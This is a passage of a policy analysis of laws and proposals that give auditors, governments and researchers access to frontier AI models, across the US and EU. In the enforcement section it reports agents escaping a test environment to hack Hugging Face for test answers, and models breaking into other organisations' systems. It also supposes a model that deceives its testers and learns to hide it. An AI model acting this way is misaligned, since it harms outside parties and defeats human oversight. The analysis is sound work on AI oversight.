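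A developer could do much less about a problem than the verifier recommended and still meet every deadline. The penalties in section 5 cover late replies and false statements but not a failure to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary's rules are supposed to specify when correction is mandatory, which may fill part of this gap. Otherwise, the government's main power to force a change is the emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophe, so regulators might learn of a problem early and still have no power to act on it. Fathom, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to let the government push companies to fix weaknesses earlier.

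### Federal law and state access rules

Section 9 of the July text would also have barred states from adopting or enforcing any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing category covers any duty to open a model, its weights or its training data to an outside assessor. A state therefore could not have given university researchers a right to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. It could probably still have required access for research on discrimination, because the ban concerns only catastrophic risks.

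The bill does not define "new". Illinois passed its audit law before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, but the audits do not begin until 2028, so whether the obligation counts as new could depend on which date is used. A company that did not want to be audited in Illinois would have had obvious grounds to sue.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July summary from Lori Trahan's office, gives the sponsors' argument that the bill displaces states only in the areas of governance that the federal law covers. That is a fair description of the subjects covered, but the states would have lost their power as soon as the bill became law, while the largest developers might have had no licensed verifier for 18 months or longer. The ban on state regulation also had no end date, unlike the three-year version in the earlier draft Great American AI Act.

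Advocates of regulation disagreed about how much this mattered. Nat Purser of AVERI, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases published. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the displacement of state safeguards and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers, who could help an auditor that a company was trying to mislead.

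Technology companies want a single national rulebook. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in working out the cost of admitting an auditor to a few frontier developers.

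On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that reverses the approach to pre-emption. It would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law does and leave stronger ones in place. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the July bill got no further than referral to House committees. Any version that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

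A floor creates a new problem because somebody has to decide which law is "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises. The July version of the federal bill has a broader access clause and higher penalties than the Illinois law, but the Illinois auditor checks more of the developer's duties, including its reports on new models. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it would probably find the Illinois law less protective. If it compared them provision by provision, parts of the Illinois audit might remain in force, and a developer could have to hire two auditors to do overlapping work.

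Illinois partly solves this problem by letting a state agency designate a federal law whose requirements, including outside audits, are equivalent to or stricter than its own. A developer that follows the designated law then counts as complying with the state act. The agency that compares the two laws therefore has an interest in keeping the state's standards high. A revised federal bill could use the same method and avoid much litigation.

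### The Massachusetts proposal for testing models

The Massachusetts Senate has gone further than Illinois or the FRONTIER Act in requiring outsiders to examine the models themselves. The amendment it published in July (Massachusetts Senate, 2026) would require both an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, and independent evaluations of frontier models at least every 120 days. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and a conference committee has until January 5, 2027 to reconcile the two chambers' versions.

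These evaluations would start from a risk report that the developer must publish and renew at least every 180 days. The report would cover every released model and any internal model that is materially more capable, and would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. The evaluator would then independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and say whether it disagreed with the developer. It would also assess how far the models could automate AI research, and whether that made the other risks worse or harder to monitor.

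Like the Illinois law, the access clause covers "materials reasonably necessary", but it also names the developer's "most capable frontier models". This addition removes most of the doubt about whether an outside evaluator may use the models. The evaluator would have a strong claim to test a model before the public knew about it, because the risk reports cover powerful internal models. The developer would also have to give reasonable responses to the evaluator's questions, and security protocols would have to be reasonable.

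Even this text leaves open how much access auditors must get, so a developer could offer ordinary API access and call it sufficient. The Senate could prevent most disputes about this by adding a list of the minimum access required, like the one Charnock and colleagues drew up for their lowest access level.

The 120-day cycle is demanding. If each evaluation took the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, outside testing would occupy about four weeks out of every seventeen. There is good reason for a short cycle, because developers now release models so often that a yearly test would miss several of them, but it takes more of the developer's staff time and creates more work for a small pool of qualified evaluators. The amendment eases this burden slightly by allowing a developer to hire different evaluators for different risks, so a biosecurity group would not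 also need expertise in cyberattacks.

A more immediate flaw in the timetable is that the first evaluators might start work before the state has decided what qualifications they need. For companies that already qualify, both the audits and the evaluations are due to start on January 1, 2027, four days before the conference committee's deadline. The attorney general would then have a year to produce a plan for the evaluators, including standards for their qualifications and possible public or pooled funding. The conference committee could fix this by delaying the start until after the standards appear.

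Anthropic has supported the Massachusetts provision, and OpenAI and Google have objected to it. Developers have understandable reasons to resist rules that give outsiders access to their best unreleased models three times a year, particularly if other states adopt slightly different versions. Anthropic's support is evidence that at least one leading developer considers the duty workable, but it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic wants nationally. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft federal bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers, calling it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

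### California's split between disclosure and verifiers

California considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. An earlier version of SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The final law only requires developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators.

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI verifiers, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify developers who volunteered. AB 1405 began as a public register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct. Such measures can make it easier to find a competent auditor and to complain about a bad one, but as first proposed, neither bill would have required a frontier developer to admit anyone.

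The table below compares the duties on developers. The Massachusetts row covers evaluations but omits the annual audit, which closely follows the Illinois model.

| Law or proposal | Who chooses the auditor | What the developer opens | How often | Whether outsiders test the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Every year | Not required |
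| FRONTIER Act, large developers (July 2026 bill) | The developer | Materials, records, personnel and systems | Every year | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (July 2026 bill) | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | Materials, records, personnel and systems | Report at least every six months | Depends on the verifier's approved methods |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (in conference) | The developer, subject to independence rules | Materials and the most capable models, with answers to questions | At least every 120 days | Yes, though the text does not fix the depth of access |
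| California SB 53 (law) | No auditor required | Nothing to an auditor | No schedule | Not required |

### No right for academics to apply

In all of these schemes, the developer chooses the auditor and the law determines what the auditor examines. Academics cannot apply for access under any of them, and if a developer refuses them access, they cannot appeal to any authority.

Some academics could gain access to models as contractors. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act could subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist group, and a developer in Massachusetts could hire a university laboratory to evaluate one type of risk. These academics would work on questions that the law or the verifier had set, and the developer's confidentiality rules might stop them from publishing much of what they learned.

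A developer normally has to publish a report when it makes a new model available to third parties, but the Illinois act exempts models shared mainly for research or evaluation. This removes one small obstacle to researcher access. A company can lend an unreleased model to a university without first publishing the report, though it still decides whether to lend the model at all.

Academics could also read the published reports. In Illinois the developer would publish a redacted copy of the audit, and in Massachusetts the evaluator would publish its own version. These reports could help researchers compare companies and choose better questions. But a researcher who read that a model had deceived its evaluators would still need the developer's permission to run experiments to find out why.

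## Government testers and evaluators stationed inside companies

A public authority that tests a model itself does not have to rely on an auditor whom the developer chose and pays. The European Commission has had enforceable powers to do this since August 2026. The US government tests models by agreement with developers, though several bills in Congress would make access compulsory. Some developers have begun inviting outside evaluators to work inside their companies, on terms the developers set.

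### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

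Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can evaluate any such model for compliance, but only if the information it obtained by request under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate models with "systemic risk", a class that covers the most capable models, to investigate EU-wide dangers, and for this it does not have to request information first.

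A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an investigation. Under the European Commission's *Article 90* procedure, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes on a full panel. The Commission may then use its powers but doesn't have to, and it can also open a risk investigation without an alert. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

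Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than the penalties in Illinois. The Commission must first hear the developer's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

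### How deep the Commission's access can go

Article 92 mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but says little about weights or activations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific and says the Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. An evaluator with this access could repeat the experiment on o3 in which researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through.

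The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more, because employees' access is only an example of what it may request. A developer therefore cannot keep evaluators out by testing less itself, as it could under Apollo Research's proposal.

Several provisions address ways a developer could grant access but still undermine the test. The Commission can specify how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, so ordinary customer limits need not apply. It can also order the developer to turn off any logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, a developer could read the queries, work out what the Commission suspected and add a filter for those questions before the evaluation ended.

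The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify a request for weights if it only wanted to check a copyright policy. A developer might argue in court that the regulation goes further than the AI Act allows, because the Act names source code but not weights. That argument is weak because the Act also refers to "further appropriate technical means", but a developer could use it to delay a test.

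The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically rule an expert out, which is probably helpful because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a developer. For example, scientific panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested Anthropic's models before release. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission can end an appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

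### First use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its enforcement powers on August 2. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

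In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article. In one case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes.

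These incidents exposed a possible gap in the Commission's powers. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that legal experts therefore doubt the Act covers the incidents, while a Commission official thinks it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. If the experts are right, a developer could refuse to answer questions about an accident in its laboratory, where a dangerous ability may first appear.

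By mid-October the Commission had requested information but had not found a breach. It has apparently not yet evaluated a model under Article 92, though it seems to be preparing to. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler, and is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman who said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

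In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) doubts that access will be enough. Developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Commission could probably already use Article 91 to ask about some of these choices, such as why a developer ended its tests after two weeks. But only the Commission would receive the answers, whereas a public taxonomy would let outsiders compare developers.

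### Voluntary testing and proposed mandates in the United States

Under the voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order, companies may submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains. A developer can in principle negotiate what access it gives or decline altogether, but it may not feel free to decline after the government used export controls against Anthropic's models that same month.

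In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act (S.5061), which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The developer would hand over the weights, configuration files and software needed to run the model. The NSA could then run and modify it on its own classified computers, without the developer watching. King & Spalding's list of what a developer must provide does not include training data or the developer's own test results, so the NSA might have to repeat work the developer had already done.

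Three weeks is also short, because it contains only 15 working days and Charnock and colleagues recommend 20 even for a minor update. The 30 days in the executive order would usually include just enough working days, but only if a developer offered all 30.

The bill defines a frontier model as any model that performs at a high level, or could be modified to do so, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover a small, dangerous model that falls below a computing threshold. But a developer might need to run extensive tests to find out whether the law applies. A new board would develop these tests and reassess them periodically.

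The NSA could not block a release. It would share voluntary guidance, and a developer could release the model after 21 days even if the agency had not finished testing. After a seven-day warning, a developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the agency's guidance. The minimum fine for a full year would be $36.5 million, which is under 0.4% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. A large developer could decide to pay the fine rather than grant access, unless a court imposed much more than the minimum.

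The two newest proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim and colleagues. This would give a regulator strong leverage to get access, since it could withhold approval until it had seen enough. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so they could have access even when no release is planned. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Both proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and both would leave stronger state laws in place.

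| Measure | Who gets access | When | Government power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (in force) | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | When it has grounds to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release | None under the framework |
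| S.5061 (bill) | The NSA | At least 21 days before release | None, only guidance |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Outside verifiers under a new regulator | Before release | Release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | While stationed there | Can block dangerous models |

### Evaluators who work inside the developer

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier developers in an essay to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would offer similar access. That month, Amodei, Altman and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI entered the accord with President Trump, though AP describes its promise more loosely, as having internal and external auditors assess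 safety.

Visiting evaluators usually see a nearly finished model. Embedded evaluators can watch it develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If an early version of a model lies to its testers and the company retrains it until the lying stops, a visitor who tests the final version may find nothing wrong. An embedded evaluator could ask whether the retraining removed the tendency to lie or only taught the model to hide it, and could check whether anyone at the company had raised the same doubt. METR had little opportunity for this kind of enquiry during its short visit to OpenAI.

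Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on September 18, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic also plans to bring in other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

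Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic could therefore exclude evaluators from a meeting without breaking any rule. Under its July regulation, the Commission can already demand employee-level access, but only for a particular evaluation. A statute could give embedded evaluators a continuing right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

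Funding evaluators independently is a harder problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic is also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

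On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter that set minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. A large consultancy may struggle to meet the condition on other business, since it earns fees by helping clients deploy AI and may want to work with the leading developers on that too.

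An evaluator can also soften its findings without anyone asking it to. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Pooled funding would reduce this pressure only if the company also lost the power to choose its evaluators. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not need the company's goodwill to keep their jobs, but years in the same offices could still make them sympathetic to the people they watch.

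California may be the first state to take up the question. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at developers of the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Their report was due in November 2026. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in the same article that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. His warning is a good reason to specify the access in detail, but a weaker reason to leave embedded evaluation voluntary, because without a requirement a company can do less than the minimum.

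Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. According to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, Hungary wants independent evaluators who have passed security checks in advance, so that they can anticipate incidents. Finland and Estonia have called for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

### New York's testing centre

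New York has funded testers without giving them a right of access. In 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the first state-run AI testing programme in the United States, at a new centre at Binghamton University. More than 80 scientists will contribute, and Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private bodies, will supply computing power. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

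The state's RAISE Act will widen this somewhat from January 1, 2027, when large developers must start publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The act does not give the centre access to unreleased models. Its scientists could still do useful work on released ones, such as sending a public model enough queries to measure discrimination precisely. But Goyal, Cen and Ho found tasks where no number of queries made up for a lack of access to the model's internals, and the centre's computing power won't help much with those. A right to request a model's token probabilities or activations would cost the state little and let the scientists use the centre's computers on harder questions.

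### Secret results and narrow questions

Governments tend to test for the dangers that worry security agencies, and often keep the results private. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) criticised the American approach on these grounds a month before the executive order. CAISI focuses largely on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway argues that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that independent institutes should also study matters such as privacy and information integrity.

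S.5061 would make access compulsory, but the tester would be the NSA, an intelligence agency, and the bill does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that finds security flaws. It might be slow to tell a developer about an ability it wanted to exploit. The EU's powers cover more subjects. The Commission can evaluate a model's compliance with any of the AI Act's duties on developers, but it has also disclosed little about whom it is questioning and why.

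Defenders of state testing reply that only a government can compel a company to open its models and then hold classified results. The point about classified results is strong, because a tester has to know a secret method of attack to find out whether a model can reproduce it, and publishing a detailed result could help an attacker. The point about compulsion is weaker. Only the state can create the duty, but it can require a developer to open its models to someone else, much as Illinois requires developers to give auditors access to documents.

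A government could keep attack methods classified and still publish which models it tested, for how long, with what level of access, and whether the developer withheld anything. That would let the public judge whether the testing was serious. None of the American measures clearly requires this disclosure.

### What reaches other researchers

The EU offers academics the clearest route to access. Most members of its scientific panel work in academia, according to the European Commission, and they serve renewable two-year terms. If the Commission appointed one of them to evaluate a model, that researcher could receive deeper access than any American law now offers an outsider. Researchers outside the panel could answer an open call. But the Commission would choose the research question, and the expert would have to keep the developer's confidential information secret. The panel met on October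 9 to discuss models that had escaped control. All its members have signed confidentiality declarations, so much of what they learn may never reach their colleagues.

Other researchers get less from the American measures. S.5061 would create a public registry of frontier models, so they could at least learn which models exist, but the NSA's guidance would go to the developers. New York's centre could share more of its findings because it works from public material, but other researchers can already study that material themselves.

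## Rights for independent researchers

Researchers who work for neither the developer nor the state have less assurance of access than auditors or government testers. The EU's Code of Practice provides for some outside evaluators to get free access to released models. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a public authority for access to data from online platforms, but it covers few AI models. Everyone else tests models through ordinary accounts, which the developer can close.

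### Free access under the EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets different rules for access before and after release. Before release, the developer appoints outside evaluators. After release, under Measure 3.5, it promises "adequate free access" to "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators, who help it watch for risks it may have missed. Researchers can apply for this access.

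The evaluators get the most capable version of the model on the market, along with its written reasoning if it produces any. They also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which may be a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse harmful instructions. OpenAI has already invited a panel of outside experts to use a helpful-only model, so this kind of access is feasible.

The developer can provide access through an API, at its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. The choice matters to researchers because someone with an API can run tests for months from a university office, while someone who has to visit the developer may get a few days.

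Measure 3.5 does not mention activations, gradients, token probabilities or fine-tuning. The Code lists the first three as possible access for evaluators a developer appoints before release. Independent researchers would therefore get roughly the model access of AL1, the lowest level on the scale Charnock and colleagues proposed, but without AL1's documents or its minimum of 20 business days. They could search for dangerous abilities, but they could repeat the experiment in which researchers edited o3's reasoning only if the developer offered more access than the Code specifies.

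Access also depends on the risk under study. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but it decides whether they are systemic. A developer might therefore not identify discrimination as a systemic risk, in which case it does not have to give access to researchers who want to study it.

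### Selection, exemptions and retaliation

A signatory must publish its criteria for judging applications. It may set stricter criteria for the version without safeguards, which is sensible because someone could use that version to cause serious harm. But the signatory judges the applications itself, and Measure 3.5 sets no deadline for replies and provides no appeal for rejected applicants. A signatory could publish fair criteria, admit only three research groups and claim that this number is adequate.

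A developer can also avoid the duty for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on the same risk. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that it scores no higher on relevant quick tests (apart from minor, harmless gains), and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This avoids a new round of testing after each small update, but it makes it harder for researchers to track how a model's behaviour changes between versions, because small updates are the most likely to be exempt.

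Signatories promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. The promise holds as long as the evaluator meets five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
- They do not deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and they collect no more than necessary if they come across any.
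- They do not deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

These rules are reasonable, and "technical" retaliation would presumably include closing an account. However, the promise covers only the evaluators to whom Measure 3.5 applies, so a student who finds the same flaw through a personal account has no clear claim to protection.

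The developer may also read and store the results of these evaluations to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it may not train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission. Evaluators appointed before release get more privacy, since the developer needs their express permission to store or analyse what they send. The developer may therefore see a weakness, and perhaps fix it, before an independent researcher finishes the study. An early fix is good for users but makes the result harder for others to reproduce.

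### The legal force of a voluntary code

The chapter matters only to companies whose models the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, a group the European Commission describes as small. The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, and following the Code is one way to show that they do. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they can also use other appropriate methods. A developer can therefore decline to sign the Code without breaking the law.

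Signing and complying with the Code does not give developers a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, although *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as doing so. The Act reserves that presumption for developers that follow harmonised European standards, and the Code itself states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find a signatory in breach of the Act even if it had kept every commitment in the Code.

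A signatory that breaks its promise does not automatically breach the Act, because nothing in the Act specifically requires free access for independent researchers. If a signatory admitted none, the Commission would probably have to show that the signatory's monitoring of risks was inadequate as a result. Signing the Code still has some practical force, because the Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 to check what a developer does, and the Act requires it to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. A rejected researcher can complain to the Commission but probably cannot enforce the promise in court.

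By July 2025, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had said they would sign the EU's code of practice for AI models, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

There is little public evidence that signatories offer the free access for independent applicants that Measure 3.5 describes. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), the company's account of how it follows the EU's rules, covers its network of invited red teamers and its work with the American and British government institutes, but does not mention such access. OpenAI may offer it anyway, but the document does not tell researchers how to apply.

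The omission is odd because OpenAI's own approach gives independent researchers an obvious role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires, argues that many risks of harmful manipulation are better handled by measures such as monitoring after release than by tests beforehand. Academics who study persuasion could do some of that monitoring, for example by comparing the methods that the public and helpful-only versions use to change a person's mind over a long conversation. In its first formal requests to developers, in August 2026, the Commission asked about independent outside evaluation, so signatories may soon have to explain which outside evaluators they have given access.

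### One application under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act takes the decision about researchers' access to data away from the company. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use it to study the systemic risks that these services create, such as harm to minors or elections, and how well the companies reduce them. The procedure for requesting non-public data opened on October 29, 2025, under a delegated regulation (a set of detailed rules) that the European Commission adopted that July.

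Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether a video platform's recommendations lead teenagers towards videos about self-harm. The team can't find this out from public posts, because it needs to know what the platform showed to whom. Each platform must publish an overview of the data it holds, with examples, so the team can at least find out what to ask for. The team could request records of recommendations or the results of the platform's own experiments with new features.

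The team applies through an online portal and has to show that:

- its members belong to a university or another research organisation
- they are independent of commercial interests, and they disclose who funds the research
- they can keep the data secure and protect personal information
- the data and the period they ask for are necessary and proportionate
- the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
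- they will publish the results free of charge.

Each member state has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The team may apply through the Dutch coordinator, which makes a first assessment, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters makes the final decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. The Irish coordinator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or tell the researchers why it will not.

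The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It also has to propose another way to meet the request, such as letting the team analyse the records on a secure computer without taking a copy. The coordinator decides within another 15 days, after which the platform can seek mediation.

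This process can take about 20 weeks to give researchers any access, even without mediation. A team that would otherwise get none may accept the delay.

### Enforcement so far

Article 40 also lets researchers who meet some of the criteria, including those at non-profit groups outside universities, get data that is already public on a platform without going through a coordinator. The Commission has used its powers mainly to enforce this simpler right. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly because X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping (using software to copy it from web pages), and its application process put up unnecessary barriers. The fine also covered two other breaches, which concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

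The fine shows that a regulator can treat restrictive terms of service as a breach of the law, a protection no American researcher can count on. But the law works slowly. The Commission opened its formal investigation in December 2023, two years before the fine, and a doctoral student who needed the data in the meantime would have had to change topic. In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

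### What would carry over to AI models

Article 40 already covers some AI models indirectly. X, for example, offers its users the chatbot Grok, so a researcher studying risks on X could make a good case for access to records of what Grok told people there. The case for access to Grok's weights would be much weaker, because Article 40 grants access to data and has no provision for running or altering a model. The article does not cover a developer that sells its model only through an API and has no large platform of its own.

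A law for AI models could copy the most valuable part of the Digital Services Act's rules on researcher access almost word for word, by letting a public authority decide who qualifies and allowing the developer to object only on a few stated grounds. The Act's rules on funding, independence and free publication would also work. The developer would publish a list of model versions and the kinds of access it can provide, instead of an overview of data. In the EU, the AI Office would be better suited to judge applications than 27 national coordinators, since it already supervises these models and has technical staff.

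The timetable would be too slow, because a developer may replace a model within 20 weeks and researchers could get access to one that is no longer in use. The authority could approve a research group once, for several years, and then handle each project in days. Developers would also have to keep old versions running for approved studies, as Bucknall and Trager suggested in 2023 for the research API they proposed.

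Access to an AI model also takes more computing power than access to platform data, because a platform can hand over a set of records once, while a developer has to run its model for every query. Serious tests of an AI agent can use a lot of computing power. Article 40 covers everyone who meets its criteria and provides no way to rank them. A law for AI models would need a budget for each project and a fair way to choose among approved researchers if they wanted more than the developer could reasonably supply.

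The vetting would have to change too. The criteria for access to platform data mostly protect users' privacy. With a helpful-only model, the bigger worry is that somebody will use it to plan an attack, and a good data protection plan does not show that an applicant can be trusted not to. Most research does not need such a model, so an authority could reserve background checks for the few projects that do, and approve a study of political bias on much the same terms as a study of video recommendations.

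Article 40's route for vetted researchers would still exclude people who aren't affiliated with a research organisation. Some of the most useful tests of AI models have come from artists and hobbyists, who need protection for the testing they can already do with an ordinary account.

### How terms of service deter testing

To test whether a model's safeguards work, a researcher has to try to break them. Companies' terms of service usually forbid this, with good reason, because criminals try it too. A company that sees repeated forbidden requests may close the researcher's account, which also cuts off access for all their other projects.

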